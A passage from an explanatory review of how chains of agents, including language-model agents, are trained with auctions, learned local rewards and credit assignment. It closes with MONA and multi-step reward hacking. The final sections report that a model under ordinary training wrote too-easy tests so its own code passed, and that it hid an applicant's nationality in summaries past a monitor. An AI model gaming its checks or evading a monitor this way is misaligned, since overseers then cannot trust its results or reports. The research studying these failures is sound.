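The financial test has only 20 questions, so the gap between 60% and 50% is two questions. Qi and colleagues also ran this test with one part of the system removed at a time. The full system averaged 52.5%. Removing the auction lowered the average to 48.0%, a drop of less than one question. Removing corrected versions of failed agents lowered it to 26.0%, and removing copies of rich agents lowered it to 33.5%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from replacing and rewriting agents. Payments may still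 help by showing which agents to copy, but an evolutionary search that scored agents in some other way might do as well.

### Auctions between competing services

*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi et al., 2026) considers a market in which different companies might own the agents. Exact duplicates of an agent make little sense in such a market. When duplicates make the two highest bids equal, the winner pays everything the state is worth and makes no profit, so its owner has no reason to take part. Owners also wouldn't want to add duplicates that compete with their own agents.

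Results were worse at the opposite extreme, when each pair of languages had only one translator. In this simulation, translators passed a text from one language to another, and a finished translation earned $1. Some stages had a single serious buyer. Under the ordinary Vickrey rule, that buyer paid nothing, and the platform had to cover the seller's income, which came to $0.88 at one stage. Under the other two rules, prices fell to almost zero, and earlier translators went bankrupt because they could no longer cover their costs. Their bankruptcies left other sellers with a single buyer, and eventually the whole market failed.

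Adding competitors with slightly different costs made the market work again. The resulting three-step route from French to Korean, through Spanish and English, cost $0.04 and avoided a direct French–English translator that charged $0.50. With two competitors per language pair, only two of the four bidding methods worked reliably, but with four competitors all of them did.

Gemp and colleagues therefore use first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid to the previous agent. To make a profit, an agent must bid less than the state is worth, which is called shading. Each agent combines a fixed language model with a small trained network that outputs an estimate v of the state's value and a fraction ξ between 0 and 1. The agent then bids ξv. The most successful method, mirror descent, lowers ξ after a win and raises it after a loss.

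They tested the market on two kinds of research question. In the first, agents search four separate collections of invented documents and another agent writes the answer. In the second, a standard test called HotpotQA, the agents have to find two relevant paragraphs among ten. Costs are in US cents per question:

| Method | Document search: success | Cost | HotpotQA: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
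| Market, mirror descent | 73.4% | 0.102 | 85.0% | 0.344 |
| Market, PPO | 40.0% | 0.053 | 58.0% | 0.292 |
| One agent, same model | 48.4% | 0.035 | 84.8% | 0.042 |
| One agent, larger model | 78.8% | 1.060 | 91.2% | 1.677 |

In the document search, the market performed almost as well as the larger model at about a tenth of the cost. On HotpotQA, it only matched a single agent with the same model and cost about eight times as much.

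Almost all the extra cost on HotpotQA came from a central assessor, a language model that scores each agent from 0 to 10 for how useful it would be next. The assessor also makes it harder to judge how much the prices help. In the document search, it is instructed to give the answer-writing agent 0 or 1 until the necessary facts are available, so its scores establish much of the right order before any agent bids. A test in which the highest-scored agent acted without an auction would show how much the market adds.

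In the third task, difficult mathematics, agents bid to write a solution, check it, improve it or submit it, so the process ends when no agent values further work more than submitting. The market answered 74.8% of problems correctly, with an average of 0.28 improvement rounds per problem. A language model instructed to decide when to improve the solution reached 72.6% with 0.24 rounds, and always doing two rounds gave 71.8%. The differences are small but statistically significant.

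### Learning what a state is worth

Prices have a clear advantage over methods that look only one agent ahead, because they can pass a later agent's needs back through the agents before it. Suppose cutting earns 10 with the knife held by the handle and nothing with it held by the blade, and carrying the knife costs 1. The carrying agent can move the knife equally well with either grip, but it can sell the knife, for 10, only if it is held by the handle. It will therefore pay up to 9 for a knife held by the handle and nothing for one held by the blade. The grasping agent learns which end to hold from this price, without knowing about the cake.

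This works only once the bids are right, and each bid depends on later bids that the agents are still learning. As in the earlier three-agent example, an agent also learns little about states it never receives, so its bid for a good state may stay too low for any earlier agent to produce that state. Qi and colleagues let newcomers win once, which ensures that some alternatives get tried.

The results for PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, show that the learning method also matters. PPO here compares each profit with the agent's recent average. As competition grows, agents have to bid more and accept less profit. A higher bid then earns less than the average if it wins and nothing if it loses, so PPO discourages it in both cases and keeps bids too low.

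### Low prices, collusion and hidden quality

Shading accumulates along a chain. If every buyer pays 80% of what a state is worth to it, and there are no other costs, a final reward of 10 becomes a price of 8 one sale earlier, 6.4 two sales earlier and about 3.3 five sales earlier. In the knife example, the grasping agent still prefers the handle if both prices fall by half, because price minus cost is 4 − 2 = 2 for the handle and 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 for the other grip. Once prices fall below a quarter of the full values, which takes seven sales at 80% each, neither grip covers its cost and the agent has no reason to grasp the knife.

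*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies how much value first-price auctions lose when bidders shade, or bid below what the job is worth to them. In the worst case, the winner's expected value is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best bidder's, because a better agent may shade too much and lose. This guarantee rises to about 82% if at least two bidders always value the job at half the average top value or more. Competition helps less when it is usually but not always present. If two bidders reach 90% of the average top value in nine auctions out of ten, the guarantee stays at about 63%, but it is about 74% with four such bidders and about 84% with 16.

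These guarantees apply to single auctions and do not carry over to a chain. By Trivedi and colleagues' measure, an auction with one bidder loses nothing, because the only possible winner wins even if it pays nothing. In a chain, a price of zero ruins the seller, as it did in the translation market. The right buyer must win and must also pay enough for the previous agent to prefer the better exit.

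Buyers can collude to keep prices low even when there are many of them. If all the cake-cutting agents agree to offer 1 for any knife, each of them makes more money, so bankruptcy will not remove them. Qi and colleagues prove that a group of colluding agents disappears if it, and every smaller group of its members that might survive, loses money in dealings with outsiders. They acknowledge that a group that at least breaks even can survive or become a monopoly. A newcomer outside the group could break the agreement by bidding slightly more, but only if it can do the same work. Gemp and colleagues leave collusion and malicious bidding to future work.

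Even an honest buyer in a competitive market cannot pay for a quality it doesn't detect. In the earlier example, a knife is worth 9 to the carrying agent if it is held by the handle and is useless if held by the blade, but suppose this agent can see only that the knife is in the gripper. If half the knives arrive each way, the agent can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 from a purchase and will offer up to 4 for any knife. The grasping agent now makes a profit of 3 by holding the blade and only 2 by holding the handle, so it switches to the blade. The average knife becomes less useful, the offers fall, and eventually nobody buys knives. The cutting agent could tell the grips apart, but its higher price for the handle never reaches the grasping agent.

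Both language-model systems can lose information this way. In Qi and colleagues' market, an agent bids the same amount for every state in which it agrees to act, so it can favour a good state over a bad one only by refusing to act in the bad one. In Gemp and colleagues' document search, the bidding networks receive little more than the assessor's score as input, so a given agent bids the same for two states with the same score. Dietterich's test for simplified descriptions could show where a price leaves out information that the seller needs.

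## Local rewards in chains of language-model agents

In a chain of language-model agents, each agent's exit state is a piece of text. To answer a question from a collection of documents, a planner might write a search query, a retriever might find a page, and a writer might compose the answer. Each agent reads the question and the previous agent's output. Designers improve these agents by rewriting their prompts (their written instructions) or by training the underlying models. Both methods require a score for each agent's output, which serves as that agent's local reward.

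Suppose a traveller asks whether dogs may ride on a certain night train. The planner writes the query "dogs on the night train", and the retriever scores pages by how closely they match it. The best match is an old page with almost the same title, which says that dogs can travel in any carriage. A newer page about all pets says that dogs need a private compartment, but it matches the query less closely, so the retriever passes on the old page. The writer's score depends on keeping to the page it receives, so it repeats the outdated rule, and both it and the retriever score well even though the answer is wrong.

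The next table puts invented numbers on the retriever's choice:

| Page passed on | Match with the query | Right answers from the writer |
|---|---|---|
| Old page | 0.92 | 10% |
| New page | 0.74 | 80% |

The last column is the exit value, with a reward of 1 for a right answer. The exit value is easier to measure here than in robotics because the designer can save the text and run the writer from it as often as they like.

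### Local rewards that agree with the final result

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *OPTIMAS*, define a property called local-global alignment. Let r_k(x, y) be the local reward for output y of component k when its input is x, and let R be the reward for the final result. The local reward is aligned if, for every input and any two outputs y and y′,

$$r_k(x,y) \ge r_k(x,y') \;\Longrightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[R \mid y] \ge \mathbb{E}[R \mid y']$$

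The expectations are averages over runs of the later components. The retriever's match score is not aligned, because it ranks the old page higher than the new one, and the old page leads to fewer right answers. A reward of 1 for any page about dogs on trains also fails, because it scores the two pages equally. A tie meets the left-hand condition in both directions, so the pages would have to lead to equally good results, and they don't.

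Wu and colleagues' method, Optimas, learns an aligned reward for each component from comparisons:

1. Run the system up to the component.
2. Sample two different outputs from the component for the same input.
3. Run the later components from each output and average the final rewards.
4. Label the output with the higher average as preferred, y⁺, and the other as y⁻.

A language model then learns to score outputs by minimising

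$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_k(x,y^+) - r_k(x,y^-)\big)\right]$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability. The loss falls as the preferred output's score rises above the other's. One language model serves all the components, with a small separate output layer for each.

Once it has these rewards, Optimas picks a component at random and tries to improve it with a method suited to its type. If the component is a prompt, Optimas generates three candidates and selects the one whose outputs have the highest average local reward. It trains a small language model with reinforcement learning. If the component is a setting, such as the number of passages to retrieve, it tries values with higher local rewards more often. Optimas keeps the change only if it improves the final results on a small validation set.

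Each change can make the learned rewards out of date. If the writer learns to check dates, old pages do less harm, so the retriever's reward now penalizes them too heavily. If the planner starts writing different queries, the retriever's reward has to score pages for queries it was not trained on. After each accepted change, Optimas therefore collects a small batch of new comparisons and trains the rewards further on these and some of the earlier comparisons.

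### Why the right order may not be enough

Alignment concerns only the order of two outputs, but Optimas chooses between prompts by their average local reward over many inputs. An aligned reward can still give the wrong average. Suppose a new prompt helps a little on one question and does a lot of harm on another (the numbers are invented):

| | Local reward, old → new | Final success, old → new |
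|---|---|---|
| First question | 1 → 5 | 50% → 60% |
| Second question | 3 → 2 | 90% → 50% |
| Average | 2 → 3.5 | 70% → 55% |

The local reward ranks the outputs correctly on both questions, but its average rises while the final success rate falls. The sizes of the rewards matter as well as their order, as with the pseudo-rewards in Dietterich's maze.

Wu and colleagues miss this case in their proof because they treat a higher average local reward as a higher reward on almost every input. Their conclusion does hold if the local reward is proportional to the expected final reward, since it then estimates the exit value. They derive that proportionality by assuming that the better output is labeled "preferred" with a probability that depends on how much better it is. In their procedure, however, the label goes to the output with the higher estimate. The labels probably still carry some information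 about the size of the difference, since noisy estimates mislabel close pairs more often than distant ones. The validation check also catches some bad changes.

Even with perfect local rewards, Optimas can stop at a poor solution. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, it converges to a point where no change to a single component improves the result, and they acknowledge that this may not be the best overall solution. Suppose the planner writes full sentences and the retriever searches by meaning. Switching both to keywords might be better, but if switching only one makes the result worse, Optimas will never switch either.

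### What Optimas achieved

Wu and colleagues tested Optimas on five systems, each with three to five components. They compared it with methods including two that rewrite prompts, one that selects a language model for each component, and reinforcement learning on the final reward. The scores are percentages, except for biomedical search, where a score from 0 to 100 measures how near the top of the list the first correct item appears.

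| Task | Unoptimised | Best rival method | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a shopper's next item | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 |
| Medical questions | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| Biomedical search | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| HotpotQA | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| Writing code | 36.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 |

Optimas had the highest score on all five tasks. Wu and colleagues report an average relative gain of 11.92% over the best baseline, but their percentages for the shopping and coding tasks match a comparison with a weaker baseline. The average gain is 10.6% over the highest other score on each task, including the unoptimised system's. Some gains are also small in absolute terms. The shopping test has 99 cases, so Optimas got only two or three more right than the next-best system.

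The learned rewards picked the output with the better final result in 78% of pairs on average, ranging from 65% on the medical questions to 91% on coding. GPT-4o judged the same outputs after reading 20 examples and was right in 50% of pairs, no better than guessing. At least for these systems, it was hard to tell by reading an output whether it would help the next component.

On HotpotQA, the learned reward was higher for short answers, and the optimised prompt limited answer length. HotpotQA's final score depends on how many words the answer shares with the correct one, and extra words lower it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better formatting rather than better research. When a local reward is aligned with the final score, earlier components are also optimised for any flaws in that score (a later section discusses how agents can exploit this).

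### MASPO and the successor's output

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MASPO*, also improve the prompts in a chain, but without training a reward model or using correct answers. A separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judges which of two outputs is better. To test a new prompt for one agent, MASPO runs the chain with the old and new prompts on ten questions and computes the average of

$$\alpha\,[\text{own output better}] + \beta\,[\text{successors' outputs better}] + \theta\,[\text{final output better}]$$

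The first and last brackets each equal 1 if the judge prefers the output produced with the new prompt and 0 otherwise. The middle bracket is the share of the agent's direct successors whose outputs improve. The weights α, β and θ are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

In the night-train example, suppose a new prompt makes the retriever choose outdated pages that match the query more closely. If the judge prefers the page but not the resulting answer, the prompt scores 0.4. A prompt that favours recent pages might lose the first comparison but win the other two, scoring 0.6.

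MASPO also saves misalignment cases, in which an agent's own output improves but its successors' outputs or the final result do not. It includes up to three of them in each batch of ten given to the model that writes new prompts, to show where the agents failed to work together. The agents take turns over three rounds. At the start of each later round, MASPO rescores each agent's saved prompts because the other agents have changed since the last scoring.

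In the main experiment, four agents based on the small model Qwen3-8B alternately solved a problem and reviewed the solution. Before any optimisation, the chain averaged 65.3% accuracy over six tests of mathematics, science and programming, the same as a single agent. Optimisation raised the chain's average to 70.4%, compared with 66.6% for the best rival prompt optimiser. When allowed the same number of calls to Gemini, the rival reached 67.9%.

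### How much the successor term adds

Wang and colleagues removed parts of MASPO one at a time:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 70.4% |
| Without misalignment cases | 69.7% |
| Without rescoring old prompts | 68.5% |
| With only the agent's own output scored | 67.8% |

The last row removes both the successor term and the final-result term, so it doesn't show what the successor term contributes by itself. A separate test of 11 combinations of weights gives some indication:

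| Weight on successors | Combinations | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 68.6% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 69.5% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 70.0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 68.6% |

This comparison is rough because the weights on the other two terms vary within each row. The chosen combination's lead also depends on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Without GPQA, four of the other ten combinations do better. But the three with a successor weight of 0.2 are still the worst, which suggests that the successor term helps.

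The judge's instructions also make the effect look smaller than it might be for truly greedy agents. For mathematics and science, the judge chooses which of two intermediate outputs is "more conducive to obtaining the correct final answer", so even the score for an agent's own output is a guess at its exit value. The 2.6-point drop in the last row of the ablation measures how much MASPO gains by running the successors instead of relying on that guess, not the difference between cooperative and selfish agents.

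Looking two or three agents ahead instead of one made almost no difference, with averages of 70.42% and 70.41% compared with 70.39%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the final-result term already captures long-range effects. Another possible reason is that every agent in this chain writes a full attempt at the answer, so the harm from a misleading output shows at the next step, unlike the harm from a bad grip in the cake task.

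### Giving every agent the same final reward

A simpler solution is to reward every agent for the final result. This aligns each agent with the overall goal, since it can raise its expected reward only by improving the expected result of the whole chain. But the reward doesn't show which agents helped. If the planner writes a poor query, but the retriever still finds the right page and the writer answers correctly, the planner gets the same reward as the other two.

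Over enough runs, the poor query will lead to more wrong answers than a good one, so the planner can still learn to avoid it. But noise from the other agents slows this learning. Suppose each of K agents makes an independent contribution to the final reward, and all the contributions have equal variance. Each agent then causes only 1/K of the variance in its own reward, and needs roughly K times as many runs to detect the effect of its choices.

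In Wu and colleagues' shopping experiment, reinforcement learning on the final reward raised accuracy from 21.2% to 21.9%, while Optimas reached 24.2% with less than a third of the data.

### Credit for changing the expected result

Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, keep the single final reward but work out a separate share of the credit for each agent. If a₁ to a_k are the outputs of the first k agents, agent k's credit is

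$$A_k = \mathbb{E}[R \mid a_1,\dots,a_k] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid a_1,\dots,a_{k-1}]$$

The first term is the exit value of what agent k hands over, and the second is the expected result before it acts. The credit resembles an agent's profit in the auctions described earlier, but it involves no bidding.

In the night-train example, suppose that after the query "dogs on the night train" the retriever chooses the old page 75% of the time. The expected success rate is then 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.275. If the planner asks for the current rules instead, the retriever chooses the new page 75% of the time, and the expected success rate is 0.625. A planner that uses each query half the time starts from an average of 0.45. Now take a run in which the planner writes the poor query, the retriever nonetheless picks the new page, and the writer answers correctly:

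| Agent | Expected result before | Expected result after | Credit | Shared reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.45 | 0.275 | −0.175 | 0.55 |
| Retriever | 0.275 | 0.80 | 0.525 | 0.55 |
| Writer | 0.80 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

The three credits add up to 0.55, the amount by which this run beat the average. The shared reward makes the planner more likely to repeat its poor query, while the separate credit makes it less likely to do so.

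COSAC has to estimate the expected results. It runs the whole chain several times and fits a simple model that predicts the final reward as a sum of contributions, one for each agent's choice. It then runs the later agents several more times from saved outputs, and uses the fitted model to predict the rewards of these continuations instead of measuring them.

Free text allows endless choices, so for coding tasks COSAC groups similar outputs and treats each group as one choice. But two plans that differ in one important word could fall into the same group and get the same credit.

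### When the shared reward does as well

Deshmukh and colleagues first compared the methods in an artificial game with known rewards. The scores are normalised regret, which measures how far the agents fell short of the best possible reward during training, so lower is better:

| Agents | Shared reward | COSAC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.116 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.116 | 0.115 |
| 6 | 0.119 | 0.107 |
| 8 | 0.119 | 0.103 |
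| 10 | 0.125 | 0.102 |

With two agents, the shared reward did slightly better than COSAC, and with four the two hardly differed. COSAC's advantage appeared only in longer chains, which fits the argument about noise.

The shared reward can also work better than COSAC when the fitted model is too simple. In another game, two agents earn 1 if their numbers are both odd or both even, and lose 1 otherwise. Neither number is good or bad by itself, so a sum of separate contributions cannot represent the reward. COSAC's regret was 0.144 with a model that used such a sum, compared with 0.104 for the shared reward. It fell to 0.084 when the model included a term for each pair of choices. The number of these terms grows quickly in larger teams.

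In an experiment with language models, four small agents answered ten multiple-choice science questions in turn. When the agents were rewarded for agreeing on the right answer, the average reward over training was 0.721 with COSAC and 0.663 with the shared reward. When the reward depended on individual correctness, the averages were closer, at 0.757 with COSAC and 0.738 with the shared reward, and the shared reward finished slightly ahead, at 0.922 against 0.903 for COSAC.

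In a programming chain with a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser, COSAC cut regret by 61%. But one of the ten tasks accounted for 81% of the improvement in average reward. COSAC apparently did better on four tasks, worse on four and equally well on two. Both experiments measured performance on the training tasks, so they show how fast the agents learned rather than how well they would handle new problems.

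### Comparing the result with one agent removed

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, study a chain of two agents. A Thinker writes out some reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. Their method, CCPO, estimates the Thinker's contribution by also having the Solver answer alone:

$$\Delta_{\text{Thinker}} = R_{\text{together}} - R_{\text{Solver alone}}$$

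The Thinker gets 1 if the Solver is right only with the Thinker's reasoning, −1 if the Solver is right only without it, and 0 if the Solver is right or wrong in both cases. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so the Solver's reward is instead a mixture of its results with and without the Thinker's reasoning. The result with the reasoning gets more weight when the Thinker has been helpful in the past.

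Li and colleagues tested CCPO on mathematics problems with two training algorithms, GRPO and GSPO. Each compares several attempts at the same problem. The table counts the combinations of model and test in which each kind of reward led to higher accuracy:

| Training algorithm | CCPO better | Equal | Shared reward better |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| GSPO | 7 | 3 | 5 |

On MATH500, the test most like the training problems, CCPO with GRPO beat the shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points for all four models. Results on other tests varied widely. On AMC23, which has only 40 problems, one model scored 35% with CCPO and 20% with the shared reward, while another scored 45% with CCPO and 57.5% with the shared reward. Each figure comes from a single training run, and CCPO used more computation.

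Li and colleagues note that the shared reward works especially well when the Solver can already solve many of the problems alone. In that case, the Thinker has little to add. In three of the trained pairs, removing the Thinker lowered accuracy on MATH500 by only 1.4 to 4.6 points.

There may be a deeper reason for the mixed results. Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the Solver's solo result doesn't change the direction in which the Thinker learns on average, because the solo attempt doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote. The subtraction can therefore help only by reducing noise, and their proof compares it with subtracting nothing. GRPO already subtracts the average result for the problem. Compared with that, the solo results can add noise, as four attempts at one problem show (this example is not Li and colleagues'):

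| Attempt | Together | Solver alone | Shared reward minus average | CCPO credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | right | wrong | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | wrong | right | −0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | −0.5 | 0 |

The Thinker's reasoning led to a correct answer in both of the first two attempts, but the Thinker gets credit only for the second, because of luck in two solo attempts that never used its reasoning. Subtracting the average of the four solo results from every attempt's reward would remove this luck, but GRPO's own averaging would cancel out the subtraction. Some of CCPO's gains may therefore come from another part of the method, such as the Solver's mixed reward.

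### What an update costs

Measuring an exit value directly requires running the rest of the chain. In a chain of ten agents, testing one output of the first agent ten times takes 90 calls to later agents, while testing one output of the ninth agent ten times takes 10. The methods differ in how often they run the later agents. The counts for MASPO and COSAC below follow from their published settings, and m is the number of downstream runs that Optimas uses to score one output.

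| Method | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Shared final reward | complete runs only, such as 12 per update in the programming chain |
| Optimas | 2m downstream runs per comparison, plus complete runs on the validation set to check each change |
| MASPO | up to 60 runs from the agent onwards per search step: four new prompts and two old ones on ten questions |
| COSAC | 12 complete runs and up to 192 unscored continuations per update in the programming chain |
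| CCPO | one Solver-only run for each joint run, so four of each per problem |

Optimas runs the later components while training its rewards, and can then compare candidate prompts without running them again. The whole process took the equivalent of 210 to 2,020 complete runs, depending on the task, about as many as the two rival prompt optimisers used. MASPO runs the later agents for every candidate, so with four agents and nine search steps for each, it needs roughly 2,000 runs, plus the judge's comparisons.

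COSAC reduces scoring but not text generation, because the later agents still have to write all the continuations. The saving is large if scoring a result requires a human expert or a slow experiment. In the programming chain, where automatic tests provide the score, generating text probably accounts for most of the cost, and the shared reward would allow many more complete runs for the same money. Deshmukh and colleagues matched the number of scored results in their artificial game, not the total computation, so their comparison doesn't show which method learns more per unit of computation.

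## When an agent should not be trained on its successor's results

The proof that exit values make a chain optimal assumes that the subtasks come in a fixed order and that the overall return is the right measure of success. There are two main objections to training an agent on its successor's results, one for each assumption. The designer may not know which successor will come next, and the reward for the whole task may itself be flawed.

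### One grip, two possible successors

The right grip on the knife depends on whether the robot will cut the cake or hand the knife to a person. A grasping agent trained on the cutting agent's critic gets better at grasping the knife for cutting but worse at grasping it for anything else. It loses some of the reusability that led Dietterich to favour context-free subtasks.

Suppose a knife held by the handle is worth 10 if the robot cuts with it next and 1 if the robot hands it over. A knife held by the blade is worth 3 for cutting, because the robot can put it down and pick it up again, and 6 for handing over. These numbers are invented. The table shows which grip the agent learns under five kinds of training, and the average value of that grip if both successors are equally common.

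| Exit value used in training | Grip | Cutting next | Handing over next | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting only | handle | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Handing over only | blade | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Average of the two | handle | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Lower of the two | blade | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 3 |
| The actual successor's | whichever suits | 10 | 6 | 8 | 6 |

Training on the average requires the designer to know how often each successor occurs. Here the handle is better if cutting comes next more than about 42% of the time. Training on the lower value doesn't require this estimate, but it can greatly reduce the average reward when one successor is rare. If cutting comes next 90% of the time, an agent trained this way still holds the blade and earns 3.3 on average, instead of the 9.1 it would earn by holding the handle.

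### Training against the worst next subtask

*Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization* (Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) develops the worst-case approach for a small simulated racing car. Tracks can combine five kinds of segment in any sequence: straight, left, right, sharp left and sharp right. The car has one policy for each kind. If a policy is trained only to reach the end of its segment, the car may arrive close to a wall and facing it, which makes the next segment hard to drive.

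They treat training as a game against an adversary that picks the next subtask whenever the car finishes one. Let V(s, σ) be the value of starting subtask σ in state s. The exit value of s is then

$$V_{\text{exit}}(s) = \min_{\sigma} V(s, \sigma)$$

The adversary needs no training because it can use the existing critics to find the worst subtask. In one version of the method, the agents train in parallel. Each learns its subtask with the current V_exit as its reward for finishing, then the algorithm recalculates V_exit and repeats. This resembles Dean and Lin's repeated guesses, but takes a minimum over successors. Any segment can follow any other, so the algorithm can't start from a last agent and work backwards. It relies instead on discounting, which shrinks the errors in each round, and Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that the values converge when the number of states is finite.

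The game is slightly harsher than the real objective, which is to do well on the worst sequence chosen before the run begins. The adversary in the game sees each exit state before it chooses. Suppose the robot picks the handle at random a quarter of the time and the blade otherwise. It then earns 4.75 on average whether cutting or handing over was fixed in advance. An adversary that could see the grip would always choose the wrong successor for it and reduce the average to 2.5. The best policy in the game is therefore to hold the blade every time, which guarantees only 3. (This example is not from the paper, which proves that a set of policies does at least as well on the real objective as in the game.)

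Jothimurugan and colleagues tested the method on tracks of up to 25 segments and on a task in which a robot crosses up to five rooms, leaving each through the left, right or upper exit. Both versions of the method outperformed all four alternatives, though the version with parallel training did somewhat worse than the other.

One alternative differs from the parallel version only in leaving out the exit value. Its agents practised from the states their predecessors left, so its failure on long sequences cannot be due to unfamiliar starting states. In the rooms, the robot sometimes left through the left half of an exit, and from there it had trouble reaching the right-hand exit of the next room.

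The experiments provide less evidence on whether to use the minimum or the average. In one variant, the next subtask was random during training, and the agents still learned good policies, though more slowly. But this variant kept the minimum in the critics' targets, and none of the reported tests used an average there instead. Both tasks also allow a good compromise. In the driving task, for example, a car that leaves a segment facing straight ahead is ready for almost any next segment. Some tasks have no such compromise, such as using a knife and then either cutting with it or handing it over, because no single grip is good for both.

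The minimum can also stop being useful if one of the possible successors always fails. Suppose the robot might next have to peel an apple, and cannot do so with either grip. Both grips then have a worst-case value of 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer one. The designer can avoid this by limiting the adversary to reasonable choices, as Jothimurugan and colleagues suggest for unrealistic tracks.

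### Telling the agent what comes next

The racing policies receive the current segment as input, but not the next one. If a planner has already chosen the next subtask, the designer can give it to the agent as another input. The agent can then hold the handle if the next subtask is cutting and the blade if it is handing over, as in the last row of the table. In principle, the extra input can't make the best policy worse, because the agent could ignore it. Dietterich similarly suggests giving a subtask the relevant facts as parameters.

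An agent has more to learn when its policy depends on the next segment. With five kinds of segment, there are 25 combinations of current and next segment, and 125 if the policy also depends on the one after that. A designer could limit this growth by telling each agent only the next subtask and assuming the worst case for everything later. Some practice can carry over between combinations, but a new kind of successor may still require more training.

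The information also has to arrive in time. If somebody asks for the knife after the robot has picked it up to cut a cake, the grasping agent can't use the request. It can only choose a grip beforehand that suits both cutting and handing over the knife, if there is one.

### When later rewards can be exploited

The second objection is the risk of reward hacking, which applies even if the order of subtasks never changes. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behaviour the designer does not want. If a later reward has a flaw, training an earlier agent on that reward can teach it to create the conditions in which the flaw yields a high reward. A greedy agent has no such incentive, because it gains nothing from later rewards.

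*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reward hacking within a single step from reward hacking across several. In the second kind, the agent needs at least two steps to get the high reward. This can be harder to detect because each step may look acceptable, and an early step can undermine the check on a later one.

Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), trains each step only on its immediate reward. Part of that reward comes from an overseer, who judges how useful the step will be later. In state s, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximises

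$$r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a)$$

where r^I is the ordinary reward for the step and r^A is the overseer's approval. The overseer may be a person or another model, and may think about the future for as long as necessary, but must not base the approval on what actually happens after the step. An agent trained this way is greedy in the sense used for chains, with the overseer's judgement as a pseudo-reward.

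### Writing tests and then code

In the main experiment, one language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, does both steps of a programming task. It first writes ten tests for a problem described in words, then writes code to solve it. The experiment used 649 problems for training and another 500 for evaluation.

A second copy of the model scores the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, and this score has a weight of 0.1. The code's reward is the share of the agent's own tests that it passes, minus a small penalty for length. Neither reward is meant to measure whether the tests cover the whole problem. To measure how good the code was, the researchers ran it on tests not used in training.

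Ten training runs of the model used ordinary reinforcement learning and ten used MONA, with the same rewards. The only difference was whether the reward for the code also trained the test-writing step.

With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on the separate tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code was better. Farquhar and colleagues show these results as learning curves, without final percentages in the text. They say the ordinary agent was already writing narrower tests after 300 to 400 training steps and was strongly exploiting the reward after about 500.

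The weights help explain the difference, as an example with invented scores shows:

| Tests | Score for tests | Own tests passed | Total reward | Reward that trains test-writing in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 70% | 0.09 + 0.70 = 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Too easy | 0.8 | 100% | 0.08 + 1.00 = 1.08 | 0.08 |

The test score can change the total by at most 0.1, while the pass rate can change it by up to 1, so ordinary training would favour the easy tests here even if their test score were 0. MONA training uses only the test scores, 0.09 for the thorough tests and 0.08 for the easy ones, so it favours the thorough tests.

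This depends on the grader giving thorough tests a higher score, although its instructions mention only validity and correctness. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, one of the researchers, said that the grader probably also scores more comprehensive tests somewhat higher. He thought this was probably the main reason MONA did not also produce easy tests, and said the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. Under that reward, both kinds of test could score equally well. MONA would then give the model no reason to choose or avoid easy tests, and the result would depend on the model's initial habits.

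Lindner defended the grader as a reasonable stand-in for a person who can't fully evaluate tests but notices when they look odd. His stronger defence is that ordinary training used the same grader and still led to easy tests, so the difference between the two methods must come from whether the later reward trained the earlier step.

The starting point was also artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by instructing it to program badly. They believe this instruction affected what the model explored and learned.

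### Approval based on a successor's results

A second experiment tests what happens when the approval comes from a successor's results. The model must summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone whether to grant the loan. In the artificial data, the applicant's income and expenses predict the rewarded decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicts it every time. A monitor penalises summaries that refer to nationality.

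With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to convey nationality indirectly, in ways the monitor did not catch. With MONA, it reached roughly the best score possible without that information, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its performance.

Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the approval with the result of a fixed copy of the model making the loan decision. The undesired behaviour returned, even though the training was still short-sighted, because the agent learned to write summaries that influenced the fixed model. This setup closely resembles the earlier remedies for greedy agents, which estimate an exit value from a successor's actual results, so an accurate exit value can still teach the wrong behaviour.

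The experiment provides little evidence about the value of good approval. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so it encouraged references to nationality, and the results hardly changed. Most of the benefit in this task therefore seems to come from removing the later reward rather than from the monitor's judgement.

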